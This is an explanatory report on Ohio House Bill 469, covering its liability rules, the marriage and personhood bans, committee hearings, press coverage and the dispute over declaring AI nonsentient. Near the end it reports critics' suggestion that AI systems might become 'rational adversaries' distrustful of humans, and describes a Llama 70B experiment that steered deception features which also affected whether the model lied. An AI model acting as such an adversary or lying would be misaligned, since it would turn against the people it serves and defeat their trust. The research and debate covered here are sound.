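# Ohio House Bill 469: reaction to Thaddeus Claggett's AI non-sentience bill and its fate in the legislature

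## What the bill says and who is liable under it (September 2025)

House Bill 469 (HB 469) is a proposed Ohio statute of twelve short sections that would declare artificial intelligence systems nonsentient, deny them legal personhood, and hold people and companies liable for the harm the systems cause. Sentience is the capacity to feel, for example pain or pleasure. Legal personhood is the status of holding rights and duties in law, which a corporation has even though nobody thinks it can feel. Most of the bill's practical effect would come from its liability rules, which would work in much the same way without the clause on sentience.

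Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican from Licking County, introduced the bill on September 23, 2025, and is its only sponsor. He also chairs the House Technology and Innovation Committee, a post the Speaker gave him in January 2025, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *Claggett Appointed as Chair of Technology, Innovation Committee* (2025).

To become law, an Ohio bill has to pass both chambers of the state legislature in identical form. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *Enacting Legislation*, a guide by the legislature's nonpartisan drafting and research staff, sets out the steps. The House Rules and Reference Committee recommends a standing committee for the bill. That committee hears witnesses, may amend the text, and needs a majority of its members to send the bill back to the full House. The Rules and Reference Committee then decides whether to schedule a floor vote,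 in which the bill needs at least 50 votes. The Senate repeats the process. The governor can sign the result, veto it, or let it become law by doing nothing for ten days. Of the 1,057 bills introduced in the previous two-year legislature, 111 became law. A standing committee's chair decides whether and when it votes on a bill. HB 469 went to Claggett's own committee on October 1, 2025, as the Ohio Senate's *House Bill 469 Status* records, and had three hearings there but no vote.

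### Definitions and legal status

Section 1357.01 of the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines "AI" as any software, machine or system that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions, including learning or problem solving" and that produces outputs by data-driven algorithms, rules-based logic or other computational methods. The definition applies regardless of labels such as "artificial superintelligence". Because it includes "rules-based logic", it covers much more than chatbots, including older programs that follow instructions a person wrote, and witnesses in committee objected to that breadth.

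Under the bill, a developer is whoever is primarily responsible for designing, coding and first creating an AI system, and a manufacturer is whoever produces or supplies it for distribution or sale. An owner is any person or company that "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" the system. This is much broader than the everyday meaning. A hospital that rents a diagnostic system counts as its owner, and so does the company that built it, because the definition includes "creates". The bill does not define "user", although its main liability rule covers both users and owners.

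By contrast, the bill defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term outside the definition, as Austin Strohacker, an attorney at the Legislative Service Commission, pointed out in a footnote to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). The term means unanticipated or higher-level behaviors that arise from complex internal algorithms and that nobody specifically programmed. The definition probably came from borrowed text. The Missouri General Assembly's *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, a bill from earlier in 2025, matches Ohio's nearly word for word and has the same unused term. Ohio may have copied Missouri, or both may have worked from a common template. The bill has no specific rule for behavior that nobody programmed, which is a hard case for any liability rule.

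The first division of Section 1357.02 declares AI systems nonsentient "for all purposes under the laws of this state", regardless of any other law. The second denies them every form of legal personhood and adds that no system may "be considered to possess consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". There is no definition of sentience or consciousness, no test for either, and no procedure for revisiting the question. These omissions seem deliberate. Ohio Capital Journal's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) quotes Claggett, whose reasons are partly religious, as saying he wants to define "what will forever and always be non-sentient".

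Strohacker's summary uses "As such" to present the bar on personhood as a consequence of the declaration. The bill puts the two in separate divisions without linking them, and a legislator could keep either one without the other.

Three specific bars follow:

- **Marriage (1357.03).** No AI system can be a spouse or domestic partner, or hold any similar status, with a human or with another AI system. Any attempted marriage is void. Claggett's concern is less with weddings than with a spouse's legal powers, such as making medical or financial decisions for a partner, Fox News reported.
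- **Company office (1357.04).** No AI system can serve as an officer, director or manager of a corporation, partnership or other legal entity, or in a similar role. An appointment of this kind is also void.
- **Property (1357.05).** The law may not recognize an AI system as an entity capable of owning, controlling or holding title to property, including real estate, intellectual property, financial accounts and digital assets.

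The property section would still let a company use software to run an account on its behalf, since the account would belong to the company. The section's second division would assign all assets "generated, managed, or otherwise associated with" an AI system to the person responsible for the system's development, deployment or operation. Three different companies may fill those roles, and there is no rule for choosing among them. Read literally, the division would also assign a client's savings to the firm whose software manages them. It seems very unlikely that anyone intended this or that a court would accept it.

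### Liability and safety duties

Section 1357.06 makes "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for any direct or indirect harm from the system's operation, output or recommendation, whether that person used it as intended or misused it. Developers and manufacturers "may be held liable" if a defect in the design, construction or instructions proximately causes harm, meaning that the law counts the defect as a close enough cause. Their liability must be consistent with the principles of product liability, the law that makes a maker pay for harm from a defective product. A user's or owner's misuse or intentional wrongdoing does not shift liability to the developer or manufacturer without proof of negligence or a design defect.

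The broad definition of "owner" complicates this division. A company that writes and sells a program counts as an owner because it created the program, but it has not "directed or employed" the program in the customer's business, so it presumably falls under the second step only. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers is a harder case. It operates the system every time a customer types a question, so it could reasonably be held liable under both steps.

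Section 1357.07 requires owners to keep proper oversight and control over any system whose outputs could reasonably be expected to affect human welfare, property or public safety. Failing to supervise the system, or to guard against foreseeable risk, "may constitute negligence". This clause is largely redundant if section 1357.06 already makes owners liable for all harm, however careful they were. A court might therefore read 1357.06 as identifying who can be liable and 1357.07 as setting the conditions for liability. Whether a careful firm is liable for damage its system causes would depend on which reading the court adopts.

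Under section 1357.08, an AI system cannot be liable, and any attempt to hold it liable is void. Section 1357.09 requires developers, manufacturers and owners to prioritize safety mechanisms that prevent or reduce direct harm to people or property. Regular evaluations or risk assessments "may be required", but the bill names no agency to require them and sets no penalty for skipping them.

Under Section 1357.10, calling an AI system "aligned" (the field's word for a system that acts as people intend), "ethically trained" or "value locked" does not on its own excuse or reduce liability. Owners must still demonstrate safety features and risk controls in proportion to the harm the system could do. Because of the qualification "on its own", a company could still offer evidence of what its training achieved.

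Section 1357.11 concerns companies behind companies. Shareholders and parent companies ordinarily owe nothing for the wrongs of a corporation they own. When a court sets that protection aside, lawyers call it piercing the corporate veil. Under the bill, a parent company, controlling entity or "key stakeholder" has no liability by this route unless the person suing demonstrates at least one of these conditions:

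1. Someone intentionally undercapitalized an AI-related subsidiary, shell company or limited liability entity in order to evade financial responsibility for damages.
2. Someone used a corporate structure to misrepresent, obscure or deflect liability for harm caused by AI.
3. The parent, controlling entity or key stakeholder exercised direct control over the AI's development, deployment or risk decisions while trying to shield itself behind layers of companies.

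Strohacker writes that parent companies may be liable only in these three situations, but the bill restricts only claims that depend on piercing the corporate veil. A parent that deploys or controls the system is itself an owner, so someone it harms could sue it directly under section 1357.06. Another division forbids companies to use corporate liability protections to evade responsibility for direct harm caused by AI, particularly after reckless, negligent or deceptive conduct.

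Section 1357.12 requires owners or developers to notify "the relevant authorities" promptly when a system is involved in an incident causing significant bodily harm, death or major property damage, and to comply with any investigation. The bill does not specify the authorities or set a deadline.

In *H.B. 469 Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*, Robert Meeker (2025), a budget analyst at the Commission, found no direct fiscal effect on the state or local governments and thought the bill might make AI liability cases easier for courts to decide. An ordinary commercial dispute gives some reason to doubt that the bill would make these cases easier.

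### A worked example

Suppose an investment firm licenses an AI agent, a program that can act by itself, from a software company. The firm installs the agent on its own computers and lets it trade for clients. The agent makes a series of bad trades and loses $200,000 of one client's savings.

Under the bill, a firm that uses an AI agent to trade clients' money and fails to supervise it is liable for the resulting harm. The firm counts as the owner because it deployed the system, and section 1357.06 makes it responsible for the harm because it put the system to work. Section 1357.07 also applies, because the trading affects property and the firm neglected its oversight. The firm cannot blame the agent. The software company is liable only if someone proves that it was negligent or that its software was defective.

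If the firm supervised the agent properly but the software was defective, the client can still seek damages from the firm, at least if section 1357.06 applies without fault, because the section's first step has no exception for defects. The software company may also be liable, but what the client could recover from it depends on what "consistent with principles of product liability" means. The Ohio Revised Code's existing *Product liability definitions* limit "product" to tangible personal property and "harm" to death, physical injury, serious emotional distress or physical damage to other property, which excludes purely financial loss. Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity center at Cleveland State University, told Ohio Capital Journal that product liability law generally does not cover software.

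If those limits apply to HB 469, the client has no product claim against the software company for lost money. She would need another claim, such as ordinary negligence, and a neighboring provision of the Ohio Revised Code leaves room for recovering economic loss outside a product liability claim. But the existing definitions govern only their own part of the code, and HB 469 uses "harm" without defining it. A court could equally decide that the legislature meant to create a new kind of defect claim that covers software and lost money. The bill does not settle which reading is correct, and the difference would be considerable for the software industry.

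In the last version, the investment firm is a subsidiary with almost no money. It is liable but cannot pay, so the client turns to its parent company. To meet the first condition in section 1357.11, she has to show that someone intentionally underfunded the subsidiary to avoid paying damages. She could instead prove one of the other two conditions, or show that the parent itself controlled the agent and is therefore an owner.

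Even proof of one condition might not be enough. Ohio courts already have a test for piercing the veil, which the Supreme Court of Ohio restated in *Minno v. Pro-Fab, Inc* (2009), and a plaintiff must satisfy all three parts. The parent's control must have been so complete that the subsidiary had no separate "mind, will, or existence of its own". The parent must have used that control to commit fraud, an illegal act or a similarly unlawful act against the plaintiff. The plaintiff must also have suffered injury or unjust loss as a result.

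Missouri's bill would let courts "pierce the corporate veil" in cases of significant harm if any one of its three conditions holds. Ohio's version instead prohibits this, with exceptions. Read literally, proving intentional underfunding would only lift the prohibition, and the court could still require the plaintiff to meet the whole existing test. Parent companies would then be harder to hold liable for harm caused by AI than for other harm. That would be an odd result, since the sponsor told Ohio Capital Journal that courts must blame the human, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". But a court might rely on the bill's division against evading responsibility to treat any one condition as sufficient.

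### Press accounts of the liability rules

Several news reports described these rules wrongly or too loosely. Signal Ohio, covering the first hearing, reported that "the developers" would be legally responsible for any direct or indirect harm. That is incorrect, because the bill holds the owner or user responsible first, and developers only for defects or negligence. Fox News named "owners or developers", Futurism's *Wedding Rift* named "owners or creators", and Ohio Capital Journal named "the user or the developer". Each pair includes an owner or user, but puts the developer on an equal footing with them. Claggett's own description is closer to the text. He told Ohio Capital Journal that if a company's software is correct, "we're not gonna blame them for somebody misusing their software".

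Signal Ohio also expected serious implications for the companies behind ChatGPT and Meta AI, which face accusations that their chatbots contributed to users' deaths. That prediction may well be right, though for a different reason. Those companies run the systems they build, so the family of a user who died could pursue them as owners. The companies could answer that the user was directing the AI, and section 1357.06 has no rule for choosing between owner and user.

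## Press coverage and committee hearings (October and November 2025)

Much of the national coverage in October 2025 focused almost entirely on the marriage ban, which takes up one of HB 469's twelve sections. Fox News put the ban in its headline. Stephen Colbert, the host of *The Late Show*, made fun of the sponsor, saying, "No wonder he's against technology, his name is 200 years old." A post on Legally Weird, a blog on the legal information site FindLaw, suggested that readers might think they had woken up on April 1. GovTech's *Which state wants to make it illegal for humans to marry AI* presented the bill as a quiz question.

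In *Ohio Seeks to Ban Human-AI Marriage*, written for the technology site Futurism, Landymore said it was "a bit unclear" what the ban would accomplish, because the mock weddings people have held with chatbots have no legal standing.

Ohio reporters generally gave more space to liability. Ohio Capital Journal began with Claggett's aim of ending "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a legal defense, and mentioned marriage only later. Signal Ohio's account of the first hearing dealt with who would be responsible for harm. The Toledo Blade's account of the second hearing, *Lawmakers seek to ban AI models that encourage physical harm* (2025), did not mention marriage.

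The split had exceptions. The Akron Legal News led with the spouse ban in November, drawing on the FindLaw post. *Marrying your chatbot?* (Perez, 2025) ran in the Newark Advocate, a newspaper in Claggett's county, under a headline about personhood, but AOL's copy put marriage in the headline. Fox News, further down its article, printed Claggett's statement that "we want the human to be liable for any misconduct".

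### Claggett's answer to the mockery

Claggett mostly replied that the weddings were beside the point. "We're not talking about Optimus walking down the aisle," he told Cleveland.com, referring to Tesla's humanoid robot, in an interview quoted in The Daily Dot's *Proposed Ohio law would block AI from doing this one very human thing*. He said the bill was meant to stop companies and "bad actors" from blaming their programs. He told Perez he feared someone would claim a spouse's legal powers, including power of attorney, for a machine. In the same interview, he described AI as "becoming close to sentient" in the sense that it can reason to some degree, although his bill declares it nonsentient.

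After the third hearing, Claggett gave a different answer. He read Ohio Capital Journal's reporter a post on his phone about a Japanese woman who had married her AI boyfriend. "It's actually happened, okay?" he said, though he granted that this part of the bill was "amusing". The post came from Polymarket, a prediction-market company, and described the wedding as the world's first between a human and an AI.

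The wedding was weak evidence for the ban. Landymore had reported a month earlier that various people already claimed to have married chatbots, so it was probably not the first. More importantly, a ceremony without legal effect gives a chatbot none of a spouse's powers. The story shows that some people want such ceremonies, but not that anyone has asked a court to recognize one.

It is also hard to tell how many people might want to. Fox News cited a survey by the marketing firm Fractl in which 3 percent of users considered a chatbot a romantic partner. Landymore cited another in which nearly a third of US adults reported an "intimate or romantic" relationship with a chatbot. The two surveys were probably measuring different things, since their results are so far apart.

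Statehouse News Bureau's *AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn among bills* (2026) still mentioned the ridicule in February, along with Claggett's reply that the bill was more about keeping AI from becoming embedded in financial and legal decisions.

### The three hearings

Six witnesses appeared before the House Technology and Innovation Committee. Ohio labels each witness a proponent, an opponent or an interested party, and an interested party takes no formal side. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page gives these dates and labels:

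| Date (2025) | Witness | Organization | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 21 | Thaddeus Claggett | Ohio House of Representatives | Proponent |
| November 4 | Brendan Steinhauser | The Alliance for Secure AI | Proponent |
| November 4 | John Crisp | Falcon Forge AI | Proponent |
| November 13 | David Edmonson | TechNet | Opponent |
| November 13 | Cory Scott | Center for Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection, Cleveland State University | Interested party |
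| November 13 | Stephanie Stock | Ohio Advocates for Medical Freedom | Interested party |

Ohio Capital Journal placed the third hearing on a Wednesday, but the official date of Thursday, November 13, is almost certainly right. BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, also lists the hearing for 10 a.m. that day. Claggett's story fits too, since he described the Japanese wedding as news from the day before and the Polymarket post is dated November 12.

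The hearing list gives only Stock's name, her organization and a label showing that she took no formal side. Ohio Capital Journal's article does not mention her, so neither source records what she argued.

### The case for human liability

Steinhauser, chief executive of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said the bill would close "a dangerous loophole". He told Ohio Capital Journal that a corporation could otherwise deploy an AI system, let it cause financial or physical harm, and then deny responsibility for what its "AI agent" did.

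This loophole may not exist in the form he described. Software is not a legal person today, so a company cannot pass the blame to it, and neither Steinhauser nor Claggett cited a case in the published interviews where a company had escaped liability this way. A narrower version of the worry is more convincing. Someone who sues for negligence has to show that a person or company was careless, so if an AI system does something that a careful company could not have foreseen, the victim may have no claim against anyone. HB 469 would help that victim if courts read its main liability rule as applying even when nobody was careless, but the text does not settle whether it does.

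Crisp, an information security officer who founded Falcon Forge AI in Toledo, started from the people behind the software. "Every algorithm has a human author, a human deployer, and a human beneficiary," he told the committee, according to The Blade, and those parties must remain answerable. He also wanted the state to go further than the bill does. He proposed technical standards for AI operating in Ohio:

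- People should be able to read and follow a system's reasoning.
- A double check should cover both factual accuracy and the consequences for humans.
- Companies should have to keep audit trails. If a company blamed its AI, the records would show which human made which decision, when, and on what data.

The last of these addresses a practical problem that the bill mostly ignores. A person harmed by an AI system may not know who configured it or who approved its use, and HB 469 has no general duty to keep records. Crisp said his company's systems can act only to the extent that they can make their reasoning legible to humans, so his firm would presumably find such a rule easier to meet than many competitors would. The basic idea seems sound, but this possible advantage is a reason for some caution about the details.

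The *Open Letter to Ohio House Reps*, posted on the online forum LessWrong, describes cases where no human can be found behind an AI agent, because someone deployed it anonymously or it kept running after its deployer died. The letter cites an Ohio court decision that links a corporation's capacity to be sued to its legal personhood, and objects that HB 469 would prevent a court from treating a harmful agent the same way.

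The gap is real, but personhood would do little to fill it. A victim can collect on a judgment against an agent only if the agent has money, and the bill would also bar it from owning any. The victim would usually do better to look for another person or company to sue. The dead deployer may have left an estate, and a company that runs the agent on its servers might count as an owner because it "operates" the system. If the deployer is anonymous and the computers are untraceable, the victim probably recovers nothing with or without the bill.

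Steinhauser also defended the marriage ban. Like Claggett, he was concerned about a spouse's power to make financial and medical decisions. The bill's general bar on legal personhood would probably already prevent marriage to an AI, so the separate ban mainly removes any doubt. The ban also would not stop a person from letting a chatbot make the same decisions by doing whatever it recommends.

Claggett assured software companies that the law would not blame them for a customer's misuse if their software was "correct". This largely matches the bill, but the bill refers to defects and negligence and does not use the word "correct". A chatbot can answer the same question well a thousand times and dangerously once, and the two sides in a lawsuit would argue over whether the one dangerous answer was a defect. The assurance is also less useful to a company that runs its own chatbot, because the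 bill treats that company as an owner as well as a developer.

### TechNet's objections and Scott's proposals

TechNet, a trade group whose members include several leading AI firms, opposed the bill, Ohio Capital Journal reported. Its main objections were that the definition of AI was so broad it could cover "any data-driven or rules-based software", that the liability provisions posed "an existential risk" for developers, and that the new rules were unnecessary because "existing product liability law already covers negligent or defective design".

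Scott was friendlier to the bill but agreed about the definition, which he said would cover spellcheck and GPS navigation. He is probably right about GPS, since finding a route is a kind of problem solving. TechNet's version of the objection goes a little too far, because the Ohio General Assembly's text also requires that a system be able to simulate "humanlike cognitive functions", and a program that only adds up figures by fixed rules arguably cannot. Still, the bill does not specify how humanlike a function has to be, so a company with an ordinary scheduling program could not be sure whether the definition covered it.

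Scott and TechNet disagree about whether product liability law covers software. The Ohio Revised Code supports Scott's view that it generally does not, because a "product" under the code must be tangible personal property. A chatbot used through a website does not fit that description well. TechNet's claim holds better for physical goods that contain software. A carmaker, for example, could face a product claim if faulty driving software made a car defective.

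Steinhauser's organization has since acted as though the matter needs new legislation. In March 2026 its policy director backed a Maryland bill that would establish chatbots as products and set liability standards for the harm they cause (Parikh 2026, *Written Testimony in Support of Senate Bill 827*). Such a bill would be less necessary if existing law clearly treated chatbots as products. This is only modest evidence about Ohio, which has its own statute.

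TechNet's broader point holds without this argument. A victim does not need HB 469 to sue, because ordinary negligence law applies whether or not software is a product. Negligence law does not cover harm that nobody caused carelessly, and whether companies should pay for that harm is a policy question in which TechNet's members have an obvious interest.

The "existential risk" is harder to assess. The developer clause follows the principles of product liability, and if those exclude software, as Scott's reading suggests, the clause might add very little to developers' current liability. The rule for owners is a greater danger to them. On the harshest reading, an AI company that runs a model for millions of people could be responsible for any direct or indirect harm that results, however careful it was. That would be a serious burden, especially for a small firm. Even so, "existential" seems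 too strong for the industry as a whole, because courts could interpret the rule to require fault and TechNet's published remarks included no estimate of the cost.

TechNet also predicted that a separate liability structure for AI would "only increase uncertainty and litigation risk". That is probably right for the bill as introduced. Courts would have to decide whether the main rule requires fault, how to choose between an owner and a user, and whether "harm" includes lost money, unless legislators settled these questions by revising the text.

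Scott also thought the bill's order to "prioritize safety mechanisms" was too abstract, and he preferred to require companies to disclose how they modeled risk during development. This would be easier to enforce, because a regulator or court can check whether a company made a disclosure but has no obvious way to test whether it "prioritized" safety. But a disclosure rule would not by itself make anyone build a safer system, and HB 469 names no agency to review the disclosures.

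Scott acknowledged that extending product liability to software would place a "significant burden" on any software company. He thought it could be prohibitive for open-source developers, who publish their code for others to use and change, and he asked for an exemption. The case for exempting volunteers who give their work away is fairly strong, since they have no sales revenue to cover damages and no control over how others use the code. The case is weaker for a large company that releases a model openly as part of its business. Lawmakers would need to distinguish between the two, or such companies could use the exemption to avoid liability.

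Scott also pointed to the GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate that would make AI systems regularly disclose that they are not human. His remaining proposal, unrelated to liability, was to replace "sentience" with "consciousness" in the bill.

### The Consumer Choice Center's critique

The broadest criticism came from outside the hearings. *Married to the Wrong Idea*, an article from the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group that favors light regulation, argues that the bill would endanger smart contracts, restrict speech and drive away investment.

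The Center argues that any smart contract operating in Ohio "could be rendered legally void" because HB 469 would forbid AI systems to "own or control" digital assets. A smart contract is a program that moves digital assets automatically once certain conditions are met. For example, it might hold a buyer's payment and release it to the seller on delivery. These programs usually run on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers, and some have no single owner after launch.

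The wording of section 1357.05 does not support this. Its first division only bars the law from treating AI systems as "legal entities" that can own or control property. It does not forbid software to carry out a transfer between two people or cancel their agreement. Where the drafters wanted to cancel an arrangement, they did so expressly. The sections on marriage and company office both call a prohibited arrangement "void", with "no legal effect", but the property section has no such language. The section also applies only to software that simulates humanlike cognition, which a simple payment program may not do.

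The Center mentions the section's second division, on assets that an AI system manages, but does not develop the point. That division is loosely worded and would have given the Center a better argument. If a smart contract does count as AI and holds $50,000 of a buyer's money, the division, read literally, could assign that money to the programmer. Even if no court would accept that result, a business might reasonably want the legislature to fix the text first.

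The speech argument is also mixed. The Center warns that a ban on AI "serving" in any capacity could prevent AI from speaking for an organization. But the bill bars AI systems only from serving as officers, directors and managers or in similar roles, so a company could still publish a statement that a chatbot drafted. The Center also cites a court case that recognized computer code as protected speech, but the property section doesn't limit what a programmer may write.

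Its concern about defamation is stronger. Under the bill, someone who uses AI to write a false and damaging article would be responsible for any harm it caused. Defamation law ordinarily requires some fault by the publisher, and the First Amendment limits how far a state can remove that requirement. If HB 469 imposed liability without fault, it could exceed those limits and make small publishers wary of using AI.

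The Center adds that companies might collect more data about their users to prove that they had kept "proper oversight and control". This is plausible, and Crisp's audit trails would probably increase the pressure to collect it. Tracing a harmful decision to a person may require some loss of privacy.

The Consumer Choice Center predicts that money and talent will go to states with lighter rules, naming Utah, Texas, Montana, Wyoming and Florida, but gives no figures. Utah already has a law that prohibits its courts and government bodies from recognizing AI as a legal person, Fox News reported. If Utah can still attract AI companies, a ban on personhood probably wouldn't keep them out of Ohio. Broad liability might, so the Center's prediction is more believable if it is limited to the effects of liability. The Center preferred a "Right to Compute" bill that was already before the Ohio legislature.

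Claggett told Ohio Capital Journal after the third hearing that he had heard the feedback and amendments were coming. He planned to work on the definition of AI in particular, "to tighten up that language on what we mean, what we don't mean". The definition was the complaint that TechNet, Scott and the Consumer Choice Center shared, and probably the easiest to address. The article reported no similar commitment to change the liability rules.

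## The dispute over declaring AI nonsentient by law (from November 2025)

Claggett was willing to rewrite the bill's definition of AI, but he defended its declaration that AI is nonsentient as permanently true. Legal scholars and AI researchers answered that a legislature cannot decide by vote whether a machine feels anything. Their argument is stronger, although part of the declaration can be read as a rule about how the law treats AI, and the bill's liability rules do not depend on the declaration.

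### Claggett's reasons

Claggett told Ohio Capital Journal that a donkey that could speak would still not be a human, probably alluding to Balaam's talking donkey in the Book of Numbers. He meant that imitation, however good, does not change what a thing is. He called AI programs "fake systems that portray human activity" and wanted a clear legal line before they became part of daily life.

Tony Rost, director of the organization The Harder Problem, reports in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that Claggett cited the Christian doctrine of imago dei as his reason for being sure that AI would never have inner experience. The doctrine holds that God made humans alone in his image, and in Claggett's view moral agency comes from bearing that image.

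On December 11, 2025, Claggett also defended his position on The AI Risk Network's *Am I?*, a podcast about AI consciousness hosted by AI safety researcher Cameron Berg and philosopher Milo Reed. The description, *Lawmaker Explains Why He Wants to Outlaw AI Consciousness*, lists the difference between consciousness and responsible agency among the episode's topics. It also wrongly calls HB 469 the first US legislation to declare AI non-sentient. Missouri's bill came seven months earlier, on February 25, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 1462* (2025).

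The difference between consciousness and agency is a problem for Claggett, because both of his arguments support the bar on personhood much better than they support the declaration of nonsentience. A donkey is not human, but it feels pain. Christians who believe that only humans bear God's image do not generally conclude that dogs feel nothing. The inference that AI cannot feel because it does not bear God's image requires a further premise, which Claggett does not give in his published remarks.

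Other opponents of AI personhood do not rely on theology. Joanna Bryson (2026), writing about artefacts in general in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, argues that nobody can build an artefact that is a human's peer, so making any artefact a legal person would damage justice and democracy. Terjesen and Ryall (2026), in *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood*, do defend HB 469 by name, along with similar bills, as drawing "a necessary line". As their title suggests, they meant a line on personhood.

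### The objection that sentience is a question of fact

Twelve days after the last hearing, Heather Alexander, a human rights lawyer, and Jonathan Simon, a philosophy professor, published *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future* (2025). They agreed with Claggett about the donkey, opposed marriage to chatbots, and thought it unlikely that today's AI systems are conscious, but they objected that HB 469 also rules on every future machine. They argued that the law can deny animals personhood and forbid people to marry them without declaring that they have no feelings. Whether animals feel is "a question of fact", they wrote, and they thought lawmakers should not rule on it.

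They also asked whether the bill might stop people who rely on AI in a prosthesis or neural implant from marrying. It almost certainly would not, because the bill restricts AI systems, and a human with an implant is still a natural person.

*If AI Becomes Conscious, We Need to Know* (Berg and Rosenblatt, 2026) made the same basic objection more combatively. Berg, the podcast host, and Judd Rosenblatt both work at AE Studio. They accepted that the bill "tackles real questions about liability" but compared its declaration that AI is nonsentient to the French Academy of Sciences insisting in the eighteenth century that rocks could not fall from the sky.

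Statutes do rest on scientific facts, so the objection needs some refining. Rost gives the legal definitions of death and intoxication as examples, and says they work because scientists broadly agree on the underlying facts. Alexander and Simon make a similar comparison with the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law that covers brain death. They overstate how often the act changes, since its text dates from the early 1980s. But unlike HB 469, which contains no test, the act requires doctors to follow accepted medical standards, so the tests can improve without a new vote.

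Rost proposes two ways to fix this. A sunset clause would make the law expire after, say, ten years unless legislators renewed it. A trigger clause would require them to review it if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had materially changed. He also cites Britain, which created a committee to advise Parliament on animal sentience. Contrary to his account, the British statute specifies which animals it covers, but a minister can add others.

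Rost goes too far in saying that laws like this close the question "permanently". Any later General Assembly could repeal HB 469, even though its sponsor speaks of "forever". Until then, a judge could not act on new evidence. A sunset clause would suit the bar on personhood reasonably well, but it would do less to fix the declaration of nonsentience, which would still assert for ten years something that nobody knows.

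The critics' predictions of harm are weaker than their main objection. Rost points to a 1996 federal law that barred the Centers for Disease Control from using its funds to promote gun control. The law did not ban research on gun violence, but he writes that funding for that research fell 96 percent. He concedes that the Ohio bill would work differently, and the difference is large because the agency depended on Congress for money, while AI laboratories do not depend on Ohio for funding.

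Berg and Rosenblatt worry about the AI systems themselves. They argue that wrongly treating a machine as conscious only wastes resources and confuses users, while wrongly denying its consciousness could create "rational adversaries" that have learned not to trust humans. This asymmetry is doubtful because companies could use claims about an AI system's moral status to resist regulation, as Rost notes, and a system could become dangerous without feeling anything. Berg and Rosenblatt also claim that the bill would write into law the industry's practice of training chatbots to deny being conscious, but nothing in the bill controls what a chatbot tells users about itself.

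None of these critics testified, and the Ohio House's witness list includes no AI-welfare group or consciousness researcher. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, a summary of a report on similar bills in twelve states, describes "virtually no organized opposition" to them and little input from experts. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Alexander and Caviola, 2026) names Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, two prominent researchers on AI welfare, but only for their general view that AI might be conscious or become so, not for any comment on HB 469.

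### What researchers can test

Nobody can currently determine conclusively whether an AI is sentient, although calling sentience an empirical question suggests that someone could. Researchers do have several ways of gathering evidence.

One approach is to start from a theory of human consciousness. Asterisk's *Are AIs People?* explains how this works for global workspace theory, which holds that people are conscious of whatever a central system in the brain broadcasts to many specialized, otherwise unconscious systems. A researcher can check whether an AI system also has separate specialized parts and a channel that shares selected information among them. The result is only as reliable as the theory. Some experts think that the right computations are enough for consciousness, while others think that it requires biology, and finding a broadcast system in a computer would not settle that disagreement.

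Another way is to study what models report about themselves. Berg and Rosenblatt describe an experiment on Meta's language model Llama 70B. The researchers found internal features related to deception, then turned them up or down while the model directed its attention inward. The model reported being conscious 96 percent of the time when these features were suppressed and denied it when they were amplified. The features also affected whether the model lied about factual questions.

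If the reports were only an act, suppressing deception should have made them rarer, so the experiment is some evidence against that explanation. It is much weaker evidence that the reports are true. A model trained on human writing may have learned to describe an inner life it doesn't have, which would be a mistake but not deception. The Cognitive Revolution's *Does Learning Require Feeling?* says the features cover role-playing as well as deception, which makes the result harder to interpret. Berg and Rosenblatt themselves say the result does not prove the models are conscious.

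Researchers can also look for internal states that work like emotions. Rost writes that in April 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported emotion-like representations inside the company's model that drive its behavior, but cautioned that the finding does not show whether the model feels anything.

Rost also cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI systems will have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. He adds that no current system is a strong candidate under any leading theory. Claggett may therefore be right about today's AI, but the evidence gives much less support to the claim that AI will be nonsentient "forever".

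### Could the clause simply fix a legal status?

The best reply to the critics is that a legislature may decide how the law treats something without claiming to describe it, as with corporate personhood. Ohio would then only be instructing its courts to treat AI as nonsentient, whether or not it is. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, writes that US law has never had a single definition of who or what counts as a "person".

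The official analysis tends to support this reading. Strohacker paraphrases the declaration as making AI systems nonsentient "for all legal purposes". Even the Consumer Choice Center, which attacked much of the bill, thought clarifying AI's lack of sentience sounded harmless "on its face".

The reply works fairly well for the first division of section 1357.02, which limits the declaration to purposes under Ohio law. It works less well for the second, which adds, with no such limit, that no AI system shall "be considered to possess consciousness". A defender could answer that "considered" refers to how AI systems are treated and that the statute is addressed to courts and officials. A court would probably accept this reading, since the alternative is a ban on holding an opinion, and researchers could still publish any view on machine consciousness.

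Even so, the comparison with corporations is imperfect. Legal personhood lets a corporation own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits. Declaring an AI system unconscious would not add or remove any such power, since other parts of the bill already deal with personhood, property and liability. The declaration would matter only in a case that depended on whether the system could feel.

Suppose Ohio later made it a crime to be cruel to "any sentient being", and prosecutors charged a company with deliberately keeping an AI system in a condition that most scientists had come to regard as suffering. Unless the new law overrode HB 469, the judge would have to treat the system as nonsentient regardless of the evidence, and the company would win. Lawmakers might still want that result, but they should be aware of it when they decide.

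Claggett presented the declaration as a claim about what humans and machines really are, not as a legal convenience. He appealed to imago dei, the belief that humans are made in God's image, and the word "forever" adds nothing to a rule about legal status, since legislators can change it. His explanation would not bind a court, but the critics were responding to the claim he made.

A small amendment would resolve most of this. The clause could say only that no AI system is a legal person "whether or not it is conscious". According to *Functional Emotions and the Pope’s Encyclical on AI*, by Will, Mitch and colleagues, Adam Bales and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind argue that people can agree on how to treat AI while still disagreeing about whether it is conscious. Bales and Gabriel were not writing about Ohio, but this wording would leave room for such an agreement.

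### Scott's proposal to use "consciousness"

Cory Scott, the Cleveland State witness, suggested a different amendment that would replace "sentience" with "consciousness". He reasoned that animals are sentient, but nobody considers them "rational decision makers on matters of importance". He took "consciousness" to convey "autonomy, reflective thought, self-awareness".

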